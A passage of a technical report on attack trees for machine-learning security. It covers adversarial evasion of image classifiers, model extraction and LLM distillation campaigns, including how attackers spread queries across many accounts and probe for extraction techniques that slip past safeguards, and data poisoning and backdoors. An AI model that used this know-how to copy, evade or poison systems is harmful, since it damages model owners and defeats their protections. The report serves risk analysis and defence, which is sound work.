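An evasion attack needs an altered input that fools the classifier and a way of getting that input to the classifier. An experiment can measure how often a pattern of stickers fools a road-sign classifier, but not how likely someone is to learn the model's internals or to put stickers on a sign unnoticed.

Yamaguchi and Aoki therefore use separate nodes for the two parts. A method node represents a technique for generating adversarial examples, and it succeeds if the example fools the classifier. A conventional node represents a step such as gaining access to the classifier, and the analyst can break it down with an ordinary attack tree.

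Earlier trees for attacks on machine learning were meant mainly to help developers who are not security experts. *A Proposal of Threat Analysis for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Morikawa, Shimizu and colleagues, 2019) presents a tree from Fujitsu's laboratories that covers only attacks specific to machine learning, including those that go through a surrogate model. The tree was meant to let designers estimate the risks within a few hours. In *ASRA-Q* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023), an expert draws one tree for each attack method and turns its conditions into yes-or-no questions, which developers answer about their own system. Some developers who tried this found vulnerabilities. But the answers show only whether the conditions for an attack hold, much like Schneier's labels "possible" and "impossible", so they do not distinguish an attack that succeeds on 5% of images from one that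 succeeds on 95%.

### From a table of methods to a tree

Security analysts can look up known software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. No such catalogue existed for evasion methods, so Yamaguchi and Aoki begin by collecting methods from the literature in a table, which they call a matrix. Each method has four attributes:

- whether it alters digital data or a physical object;
- whether the alteration is for an individual input or is universal, meaning that it works on many inputs;
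- whether the calculation takes one step or many;
- whether the attacker has white-box access, queries the target, or prepares the attack on a surrogate.

For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early attack on neural networks, is digital, individual, one-step and white-box.

Methods with the same attributes can usually work in the same kind of attack. The analyst next describes attack scenarios, each with its attributes, the conventional steps it requires and the methods that fit it. Every method in the matrix must appear in at least one scenario. The analyst then uses a fixed pattern to turn each scenario into a branch, and merges branches with the same upper nodes.

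In the road-sign tree, one branch describes an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign:

- Fool the road-sign classifier (root)
  - Physical
    - Individual
      - Iterative (many steps)
        - White-box
          - Sticker attack (scenario, AND)
            - Methods (OR)
              - RP2
            - Conventional steps (AND)
              - Get information about the model
              - Put the stickers on the sign

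RP2, short for "robust physical perturbations", is a method for designing stickers that fool a classifier. The attacker designs the stickers for one particular sign and has time for a long calculation beforehand. The calculation uses the classifier's internals, so the attacker first needs information about them.

The four nodes between the root and the scenario, such as "iterative" and "white-box", sort the scenarios into groups. This is unusual for an attack tree, where such nodes are normally subgoals that the attacker achieves. The link to each group is weighted by how often attackers choose that group. In the road-sign tree, the physical group should have a higher weight than the digital one, because a digital attacker would have to intercept images between the car's camera and the classifier and alter them in real time.

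A low weight on the digital branch may still overstate the attacker's chance of success. *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* reports tests of FGSM and SimBA, a query-based method, in a driving simulator. The attacks led to collisions in more than 60% of urban runs and more than 95% of motorway runs, compared with 12% and 3% without an attack. But even the fastest attack would have to run at least 60 times faster to keep up with a real vehicle. The digital branch therefore needs a step such as "alter the images in real time", with a value close to zero until attacks become fast enough. A weight for how often attackers choose the branch cannot replace this step, because it would still give some attackers a chance of success.

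### Calculating probability and queries

Suppose that method $m$ has a measured error rate $e_m$ and an ease of use $u_m$, and that conventional step $c$ succeeds with probability $p_c$. The probability for a scenario is

$$p_{\text{scenario}} = \max_m\,(e_m u_m) \times \prod_c p_c$$

These are the usual rules for the likeliest single attack. For the attribute nodes and the root, Yamaguchi and Aoki use a weighted average of the children:

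$$p_{\text{node}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

They also calculate the smallest number of queries that a black-box attack needs. Each method and each conventional step has its own number of queries, and

$$q_{\text{scenario}} = \min_m q_m + \sum_c q_c, \qquad\qquad q_{\text{node}} = \min_i q_i$$

This is the minimum-cost calculation from earlier in the report, but it counts queries instead of money. It leaves out white-box branches because they need no queries and would always make the minimum zero.

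The paper illustrates both calculations with a small tree that has three routes:

| Route | Best method | Conventional steps | Probability | Queries |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prepare the attack on a surrogate | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0004 | 0.000216 | 500 |
| Query the target | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 700 |
| White-box attack | Not broken down | Not broken down | 0.0072 | Left out |

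The minimum at the root, 500 queries, comes from the surrogate route. The query route needs 200 more queries but is about 100 times as likely to succeed. As with cost and probability in the malicious-file example, the query count and probability at the root belong to different attacks, so an analyst should not read them as a pair.

The paper gives the probability at the root as 0.00109, which cannot be right. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and every way of assigning them to the three routes gives a weighted average between 0.0045 and 0.0157. One assignment gives 0.01109, so the printed figure is probably missing a digit. With the weights from the experiments (0.1 for white-box attacks, 0.3 for the surrogate route and 0.6 for the query route), the probability at the root would be 0.0143.

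### Results for three classifiers

The three classifiers recognised German road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and items of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images. Yamaguchi and Aoki tested the methods on 50 images and limited how much each method could alter an image. A single image therefore changes an error rate by two percentage points, and a later section covers the resulting uncertainty.

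They assigned the remaining values by judgement. They gave methods in ART, a public software library, an ease of use of 0.9 and other methods 0.7. They gave every conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1.

| | Road signs | Pneumonia | Clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Methods in the matrix | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Scenarios | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes in the tree | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| Method nodes | 9 | 14 | 14 |
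| Conventional nodes | 23 | 28 | 18 |
| Attack probability at the root | $5.39 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.58 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.05 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Minimum queries | 215 | 10 | 50 |

There are more method nodes than methods because one method can appear in several scenarios. The black-box attack that needed the fewest queries was to train a surrogate on public data. The attacker then needs only enough queries to learn what kinds of answer the target gives.

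### Why adversarial training raised the total

Yamaguchi and Aoki then used the clothing tree to compare four mitigations. The first was adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. The second made surrogates less accurate, which the researchers simulated by training the surrogate on half as much data. The third made it harder to get query access, and the fourth blocked accounts that sent too many queries.

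| Mitigation | Attack probability (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---:|
| None | 105 |
| Adversarial training | 158 |
| Weaker surrogates | 104 |
| Harder query access | 53.8 |
| Query limit | 2.79 |
| Adversarial training and harder query access | 79.5 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 |

Adversarial training raised the attack probability by half, even though it stopped the white-box attacks and reduced the error rates of most methods on the surrogate route to zero. One method on the query route became more effective, and this raised the value of the whole scenario because a scenario takes the value of its best method.

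In the table, the query limit sets every attack that works by querying the target to zero, so the remaining 2.79 comes from the other two routes. The query route must account for the other 102.2, or 97% of the total. Adversarial training cuts the contribution of the other two routes by about half, to 1.31, but raises that of the query route by about half, to 156.7. The result for harder query access supports this breakdown, since halving 102.2 and adding 2.79 gives 53.9, close to the reported 53.8.

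Against the original classifier, SimBA had a value of 0.56 with 100 queries, and dividing that by its ease of use gives an error rate of 62%. If SimBA was the best query method both before and after adversarial training, its error rate must have risen to about 95%. Yamaguchi and Aoki do not explain the rise. Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so some of the errors may have occurred without any attack.

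The result is still a good argument for using a tree, because a tree directs attention to the method an attacker would choose. Someone who looked only at the average error rate over all methods might have concluded that adversarial training had made the system safer. The experiment used only 50 images, one training run and one dataset, which is too little evidence to conclude in general that adversarial training helps attackers who use queries.

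### Averaging over the attacker's options

Taking the maximum assumes that the attacker compares the options and picks the best, whereas a weighted average assumes a population of attackers with fixed habits, some of whom choose a poor option even when a better one is available.

Suppose a system has one weakness, which an attacker can exploit with probability 0.4, and a second appears that works with probability 0.1. An attacker who picks the best option still succeeds with probability 0.4. With equal weights, the average falls to

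$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

The extra weakness makes the system look safer, so an owner could improve its score by adding a way in that rarely works.

The average is right for some questions, such as what share of attacks will succeed across the thousands of similar systems an insurer covers. If half of all attackers actually switch to the weaker option, 25% of attacks will succeed instead of 40%. But the weights then have to be actual frequencies, and the insurer has to update them whenever attackers change their behaviour.

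Attackers are especially likely to change their behaviour when a defence blocks their usual route. In the paper's small tree, the weighted average is 0.0143. If the owner blocks the query route and the weights stay the same, the average falls to 0.0008, about an eighteenth as much. With those weights, 60% of attackers still try the blocked route. An attacker who picks the best route would switch to the white-box attack, and the probability would fall only from 0.0225 to 0.0072, about a third of its earlier value. The 37-fold reduction from the query limit in the clothing experiment also depends on the weights staying the same.

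Mixing the two rules also makes the result depend on how the analyst sorts the methods, even though the attacker has the same methods either way. Suppose two methods have values of 0.4 and 0.1, and the conventional steps are certain to work. If both methods belong to the same scenario, its value is 0.4. If they differ in one attribute, such as the number of calculation steps, the pattern puts them on separate branches, and with equal weights the value is 0.25.

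The query calculation does not have this problem, because it takes the minimum at every choice. The attacker in that calculation therefore chooses the branch with the fewest queries, while the attacker in the probability calculation picks a branch at the same node out of habit. An analyst could make the two consistent by taking the maximum probability at every choice. Even the maximum may be too low for an attacker who tries several methods in turn. How much too low depends on whether the methods fool the classifier on the same images.

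### How much of the result was measured

The error rates are the only measured values in the probability calculation. In the sticker branch, the other values are the ease of use of RP2, which is 0.7, and the probabilities of the two conventional steps. Even if the stickers fooled the classifier on every test image, the branch could have any value from

$$0.7 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00007 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.007$$

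depending on where the analyst puts those two steps in the range from 0.01 to 0.1. That is a hundredfold difference, before any weights. By comparison, if the stickers fooled the classifier on only half the images, the value would fall by half. For a scenario with three conventional steps, the range is a thousandfold. The smallest error rate above zero in a test with 50 images is 2%, so measured rates above zero can differ by a factor of at most 50.

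The three systems' attack probabilities are therefore a poor measure of how easy their classifiers are to fool. The probability for the clothing classifier is about 120 times that for the pneumonia classifier, but this may be only because the attacker must complete more steps, or steps with lower assigned values, to reach the pneumonia classifier.

The low totals can also be falsely reassuring. By the calculation above, SimBA fooled the clothing classifier on about 62% of images with 100 queries, yet the root has a probability of about 0.1% because of the assigned values. An ordinary customer with an account already has query access, so 62% is much closer to that customer's actual chance of success. It would help to report separately the chance of completing the conventional steps and the probability of success for an attacker who has completed them.

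The total also combines probabilities that mean different things, so a city could not use $5.39 \times 10^{-5}$ to estimate how many cars will misread its road signs.

Comparing the same system before and after a change is safer, because most of the assigned values stay the same. The mitigation experiment does this, but it measured the effects of only two of the four mitigations. Yamaguchi and Aoki tested the attacks again for adversarial training and weaker surrogates, and the attack probability rose or barely changed. They assumed the effects of the other two, halving the probability of one step for harder query access and setting the blocked methods to zero for the query limit. Only the two mitigations with assumed effects worked well. The tree showed how much of the total depended on the query route, but not whether the owner could actually block that route.

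### Query limits and multiple accounts

Yamaguchi and Aoki base the query limit on the minimum number of queries an attack needs, which was 50 for the clothing classifier. All the methods that work by querying the target needed more, so Yamaguchi and Aoki considered a system that blocks any account sending more than 50 queries. The surrogate attack that needs exactly 50 is still possible under this limit.

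Setting the blocked methods to zero assumes that an attacker has only one account. SimBA used 100 queries, which an attacker could spread over two accounts. With a limit of $L$ queries per account, an attack that needs $q$ queries needs about $q/L$ accounts. The limit may make the attack much harder if each account requires a company registration and a contract, but hardly any harder if it requires only an email address. The same limit gives more protection if the owner can recognise that several accounts belong to the same person.

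The reported benefit is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a share $s$ of the attacks on the query route avoid the limit by using several accounts. In units of $10^{-5}$, the attack probability with the limit is then

$$2.79 + 102.2\,s$$

If $s$ is only 2.7%, the attack probability is twice the reported value. If $s$ is 10%, the probability is about 13, so the limit reduces the original value of 105 by a factor of 8 instead of 37.

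The best choice of mitigations can also change with $s$. With adversarial training and the limit together, the attack probability is $1.31 + 156.7\,s$. Yamaguchi and Aoki found this combination to be the best, which is true if nobody avoids the limit. Once $s$ exceeds about 2.7%, the limit works better without adversarial training, because adversarial training makes the classifier easier to fool through queries for attackers who get around the limit.

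The limit could also be more effective than this suggests, since some attackers would give up. But an attacker who stays within 50 queries might still succeed on some images. The researchers ran SimBA for 100 queries, and the error rate after 50 was not necessarily zero. Measuring the error rate at several numbers of queries would give the analyst a curve showing the attacker's chance of success under any proposed limit.

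The minimum number of queries an attack needs is a poor basis for a query limit because it doesn't reflect how many queries honest users make. The minimum for the pneumonia classifier was 10, which a hospital would quickly exceed. The minimum can also fall whenever someone publishes a more efficient attack, so the owner has to keep recalculating it.

### Work since 2023

Yamaguchi and Aoki have not revised the paper since December 2023, and there appears to be no follow-up, or any other evasion tree with measured error rates, from 2025 or 2026. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) provides newer measurements for FGSM, SimBA and RP2, and for defences that include adversarial training. Its road-sign tests use YOLOv8, a model that finds objects within a larger scene. An analyst could use the results in a tree for a car with a similar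 model, after checking what counted as a successful attack.

Some recent risk assessments use verbal ratings instead. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) consider a sticker on a vehicle that makes another car's vision system detect an empty road. They rate the attack's feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and its impact as high, because it could cause a crash. Together, these ratings make the attack a high risk. The rating is quick to produce and easy to explain, but it does not depend on how often the sticker works.

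Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, use published success rates without drawing a tree. Their program scores how feasible each attack is from the system owner's answers to a questionnaire, then multiplies this by an average success rate from papers on similar attacks and systems. It combines the digital and physical versions of an attack with the OR rule for independent steps. If the two have likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1, the result is

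$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.1) = 0.46$$

Adding another way to attack therefore never lowers the score, whereas it can lower a weighted average. Assuming independence may make the result too high, because both versions exploit the same model.

Other parts of FRAME's calculation are less convincing. It rescales feasibility so that the least feasible attack on the list scores 0 and the most feasible scores 1. A defence that made every attack half as feasible would therefore hardly change the scores. The printed formula for impact multiplies together one minus the severity of each kind of harm, so more severe harm lowers the score, although Shapira and colleagues state that the score should rise. They presumably meant to subtract the product from 1.

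For some goals, the attacker has to fool the classifier many times. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) relates the number of altered ballots to the chance of changing an election result when classifiers read the ballots. Suppose that a candidate leads by 100 votes and that each altered ballot has a 0.3 probability of moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up. Each such error narrows the lead by two votes, so the attacker needs 51 errors. If errors are independent, 150 altered ballots change the result with a probability of about 16%, and 200 do so with a probability of about 93%. A tree with a single leaf "the classifier misreads the ballot", assigned a probability of 0.3, would leave out both the number of altered ballots and the number of errors needed. The analyst needs a node that requires at least 51 successes, which ordinary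 AND and OR nodes can express only by listing every possible combination of ballots.

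## Model extraction, where success is a matter of degree

An attacker trying to copy a model can end up with anything from a rough imitation to the original weights. What counts as success depends on what the attacker wants the copy for, so "extract the model" is too vague a goal for the root of an attack tree.

### Five extraction goals

Let $f$ be the target, $g$ the attacker's model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The probabilities below are over inputs drawn from the analyst's chosen test distribution.

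| Goal | Success criterion | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $P(g(x)=y) \ge P(f(x)=y)$ | A company that wants to sell a rival service |
| Fidelity | $P(g(x)=f(x)) \ge t$ for a chosen threshold $t$ | Someone preparing an evasion attack |
| Functional equivalence | $g(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input | Someone who must predict every answer the target gives |
| Partial parameter recovery | Certain weights of $f$ are known to within a chosen error | A rival who wants to learn the model's size or design |
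| Theft of the weight file | The attacker holds a usable copy of all the weights | Anyone who wants to run the model itself |

An attacker who obtains a usable weight file has also achieved all the other goals, but achieving another goal doesn't necessarily give the attacker that file. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer of a network changes its weight file but not its outputs, so a functionally equivalent copy can have a different file. Recovering some of the parameters may not produce a working model at all.

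Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs may agree on as few as 80%, because their errors can fall on different inputs. A copy that agrees with a 90%-accurate target on 95% of inputs can have an accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%. Oliynyk and colleagues also list five other terms for fidelity in the literature, including the confusing "extraction accuracy".

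High fidelity can also mean very little. Suppose a malware classifier flags 2% of files. A "copy" that labels every file harmless agrees with it 98% of the time and takes no queries to build. The analyst should therefore measure agreement separately on flagged and unflagged files. An attacker who plans evasion most needs the copy to agree with the original near the boundary between the two classes, and a test on ordinary files may contain few inputs from that region.

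Each goal needs its own root, as the security properties did earlier, because an OR node over all five would show only how hard the easiest one is to achieve.

### A tree for copying and theft

The following tree combines copying through queries with conventional theft. The attacker either sells a rival service or evades the original model, and needs a stand-in for the model in both cases:

- Profit from someone else's model (OR)
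  - Sell a rival service (SAND)
    - Obtain a stand-in for the model †
    - Find customers for it
  - Get a malicious file past the model (SAND)
    - Obtain a stand-in for the model †
    - Prepare the file on the stand-in
    - Submit the file to the live model

The node marked † has its own subtree:

- Obtain a stand-in for the model (OR)
  - Copy the model through queries (SAND)
    - Get one or more accounts
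    - Collect answers
    - Train a model on them
  - Steal the weight file (OR)
    - Break into a server that holds it
    - Bribe an employee
  - Read the parameters from the hardware that runs the model

In the second branch of the first tree, the attacker copies the target model and uses the copy as a surrogate to work toward evasion. A stolen weight file serves the same purpose and gives the attacker white-box access to the target itself.

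The two branches share the † node, but they may need copies of different quality. If the rival service needs 90% agreement and the evasion attack only 80%, an attacker who wants both has to make only one copy, with 90% agreement.

A defence against one branch can help an attacker on another. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared copies of adversarially trained image classifiers with copies of ordinary ones. The copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with the original, using less than 0.75 times as many queries. These are the largest differences, and a factor of 1.2 is possible only where the copies of ordinary models were fairly poor, because 1.2 times anything above about 83% exceeds 100%. Still, an owner who uses adversarial training against evasion should also recalculate the cost of copying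 the model.

### Cost as a function of quality

Most leaves in the tree can carry a cost and a probability of success. "Collect answers" cannot, because the attacker decides how many answers to buy. Take an invented classifier that charges a tenth of a cent per query:

| Queries | Cost | Agreement of the resulting copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | $10 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | $100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.95 |

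The minimum cost of $10 and the maximum agreement of 0.95 come from different copies of the model. "Extract the model" has no single cost here, so the leaf should record the whole curve of cost against agreement.

In this example, the share of inputs on which the models disagree halves each time the number of queries $n$ rises tenfold. A curve through the three points is

$$\text{agreement}(n) = 1 - 0.20 \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^{-0.301}$$

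Once the analyst has chosen a threshold, they can read the cost of reaching it off the curve. A copy with 85% agreement costs about $26. If the trend continued, a copy with 99% agreement would take about 210 million queries and cost $210,000. That is far more queries than in the largest measurement, and a real curve could flatten long before then, for instance because the attacker's model is too small to imitate the target more closely.

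The curve is similar to the investment functions of Pieters and Davarynejad, except that spending more improves the result instead of the probability of success. The quality of the copy can then determine the probability that a later step succeeds. Suppose an evasion attack works with probability 0.30, 0.50 or 0.55 when the attacker prepares it on the copy with 80%, 90% or 95% agreement. Ignoring other costs, an attacker who gets one try should buy the $10 copy if success is worth between about $33 and $450, the $100 copy if it is worth between $450 and $18,000, and the $1,000 copy if it is worth more than $18,000. The best copy for evasion may therefore be much less faithful than the most expensive one.

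An analyst whose software accepts only single values can put three leaves under an OR node, one for each copy. The attacker chooses between these leaves, unlike the bands discussed earlier, where chance determined the copy's quality, so the software must take the best option. The OR rule for independent attempts would give a probability of $1 - 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.84$, as if the attacker had made three unrelated copies and attacked from each.

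Stealing the weight file costs the same whatever level of agreement the attacker needs. If theft cost $50,000 and always worked, queries would be cheaper only for agreement below about 98.5%. The OR node therefore needs its own curve, which takes the lower of the two costs at each level of agreement. Making queries more expensive lowers that threshold, so an owner who protects only the query service gives more attackers a reason to try the server or the staff.

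### What a query limit does to each goal

Suppose the owner of the invented classifier blocks every account after 50,000 queries. An attacker with one account can still build a copy with about 88% agreement. The limit affects the other goals very differently:

| Goal | Queries needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% agreement | 10,000 | 1 |
| 90% agreement | 100,000 | 2 |
| 95% agreement | 1,000,000 | 20 |
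| 99% agreement (extrapolated) | 210 million | 4,200 |
| Theft of the weight file | 0 | 0 |

A query limit is least effective against an attacker who wants accuracy, because the attacker can also train on correctly labelled examples from elsewhere. An attacker who wants fidelity has to reproduce the target's mistakes as well, and can learn those only from the target's answers.

Exact recovery of parameters can have a sharp threshold. If each query yields one equation, an attacker who knows nothing else about a model with 1,000 independent unknown weights needs at least 1,000 queries to recover them all. A limit of 900 queries per account would prevent exact recovery from one account, but a limit of 1,100 might not. If the attacker's goal is fidelity instead, raising the limit from 900 to 1,100 would improve the copy only slightly.

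### Published extraction costs

The best-known early results concern small models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made equivalent copies of models they had trained on commercial services. Copying two simple classifiers on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the larger attack cost about 15 cents. Copying two decision trees on another service, BigML, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A limit of 50,000 queries would not have stopped any of these attacks.

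Neural networks take more queries. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), recovered the weights of a small network directly instead of training an imitation. A network with about 100,000 weights took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on nearly every test image. They attacked their own network, so they paid no query fees.

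In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of two much larger models, OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They obtained the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, so these prices apply only to an attack tree for the services as they were before the changes.

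These results are not directly comparable. The 15-cent attack copied a very simple model completely, while the $20 attack recovered part of two complex models exactly but produced no working copy of either. An analyst can use a published cost only for a tree with the same goal and a similar target.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Companies that build large language models are now mainly concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers). It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax,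 over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The numbers seven months later were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes these campaigns to five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
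| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These counts do not measure the number of training examples. Anthropic found that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, and Anthropic found that Moonshot had saved at least some of those answers for training.

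Attackers can get around per-account query limits by spreading their queries across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 700 exchanges per account. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account per day. In a separate campaign against OpenAI, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts in two days (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). That is an average of four prompts each, and no honest customer would accept a limit that low. Even if the model's owner can tell which accounts belong together, banning them may only delay the attacker. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

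The disclosures are better evidence for a leaf value that counts exchanges than for one that measures cost. At one cent per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, and at ten cents about $15 million. The real price depends on the length of the answers, and many of the accounts ran on stolen payment details or resold access. The attributions come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic describes some of its evidence, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI linked part of the campaign it reported to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson points out that it gave no technical evidence.

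### Measuring the defences

Much of this effort targets the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) explains that companies have an incentive to hide or summarise this reasoning because competitors can use it to reproduce the model's abilities cheaply through distillation. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that this is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning.

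Recent defences have had large measured effects. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the estimate can include only collection that Anthropic can detect. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that in OpenAI's internal tests the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

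Cutting an attacker's data by 99% may reduce their success by much less. On the invented curve above, an attacker who collects a million answers reaches 0.95 agreement. A 90% cut leaves 100,000 answers and 0.90 agreement, and a 99% cut leaves 10,000 answers and 0.80 agreement. Whether the defence has stopped the attack depends on the threshold for success, and the attacker might restore the original quality by making 10 to 100 times as many requests.

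The 0.2% could be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, or it could mean that one technique in 500 works every time. In the second case, the attacker only needs to find that technique. Anthropic observed a company sending over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If one technique in 500 were reliable, such a test would find about 24. For that attacker, the leaf should include the cost of the search, then a success rate near 1, at least until the model's owner notices and blocks the technique.

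Charging for blocked requests makes an attacker's search more expensive. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic resumed charging on September 24, 2026 for requests blocked by safeguards that wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. In a cost calculation, the attacker then loses money as well as time on a blocked request. Honest customers also pay when a safeguard blocks their requests by mistake.

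### Gaining capability without making a copy

A company that distills a rival's model may want to make its own model better at programming rather than to copy the rival's, and would be happy for the two models to disagree wherever its own is right. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to "help train, reproduce, or improve another model". Only reproducing the model is extraction in the sense of the five goals, so improving another model needs its own criterion for success.

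The natural measure is the gain over what the company could have done without the answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computing power is available for training. If $S(n, C)$ is the student's test score after training on $n$ answers with computing power $C$, the gain is

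$$G(n, C) = S(n, C) - S(0, C)$$

The attack succeeds if $G$ reaches a chosen threshold. The leaf now needs a surface instead of a curve, because the attacker can spend money on either answers or computing. Fidelity does not appear in the formula.

The same pair of scores can indicate a modest defence or a very effective one, depending on the baseline $S(0, C)$. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. If the student would have scored 60% without any of Claude's answers, summarising reduced the gain from 20.4 to 11.8 points, a cut of 42%. If it would have scored 70%, summarising reduced the gain from 10.4 to 1.8 points, a cut of 83%.

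The owner of the teacher can count exchanges but cannot observe how good the rival's model would be without the teacher's answers, since the rival would have to train a second model without them. In a joint 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence of gain because a company might collect far more than it needs, and Anthropic's research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. The advisory also lists models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which came out months after the original R1. The list must therefore refer at least partly to later versions, and it cannot show how much distillation contributed to the first R1.

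A rival may also value distillation for the time and money it saves, even if its model would have reached the same final score without it. The criterion could then be "reaches a score of 80% at least six months sooner". This again requires an estimate, in this case of when the rival would have reached that score without distillation.

The owner also can't use the subjects of the exchanges to judge how much the attacker has gained. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. An owner worried about misuse could therefore make the root of the tree "a model with this dangerous ability is available without safeguards". A student could meet that goal while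 scoring well below its teacher on most tests.

For these goals, the attacker can often choose another teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to distill the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attack, so Zhipu switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which it judged to have weaker protection. In a tree for Zhipu's goal, these teachers are children of an OR node, and protecting Fable raises the attacker's minimum cost only to that of the next cheapest teacher. A tree whose root is "distill Claude Fable" would leave out the other teachers, so the same defence would look like a complete success.

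## Data poisoning, where success depends on later training

An attacker who poisons training data finishes most of the work before the model exists. The developer then collects the data, filters it, trains a model and often trains it further on other data. Any of these steps can undo the attack, and the attacker may never learn which one did. A tree for data poisoning therefore needs several leaves that describe what happens to the attacker's samples rather than what the attacker does.

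### Three goals and the developer's tests

*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower general measures such as accuracy, from semi-targeted attacks on one class and targeted attacks on particular inputs. It counts backdoors as targeted attacks, but in an attack tree they are easier to handle under their own root, because their success criterion also covers inputs without the trigger.

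A developer will not knowingly deploy a model that fails its ordinary tests, so each criterion has two parts:

| Goal | What the attacker wants from the deployed model | What the ordinary tests must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lower general accuracy | Accuracy at least $t$ points below that of a model trained on clean data | A loss too small for the developer to reject the model |
| Errors on chosen inputs | The attacker's answer on those inputs | Normal accuracy overall |
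| Backdoor | Misbehaviour on at least a chosen share of inputs with the trigger | Normal behaviour without the trigger |

The two parts conflict when the goal is to lower general accuracy. In the earlier example, poisoning lowered accuracy by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the attacker needs a drop of at least 3 points and the developer rejects any model that has lost 6 or more, the attack succeeds with probability $0.69 - 0.16 = 0.53$. Adding poison until the average drop is 7 points reduces the probability to 0.29, because the developer rejects most of the models. Under the standard definition of an attack tree, extra steps never make a successful attack fail, so the analyst has to set the amount of poison before calculating the probability.

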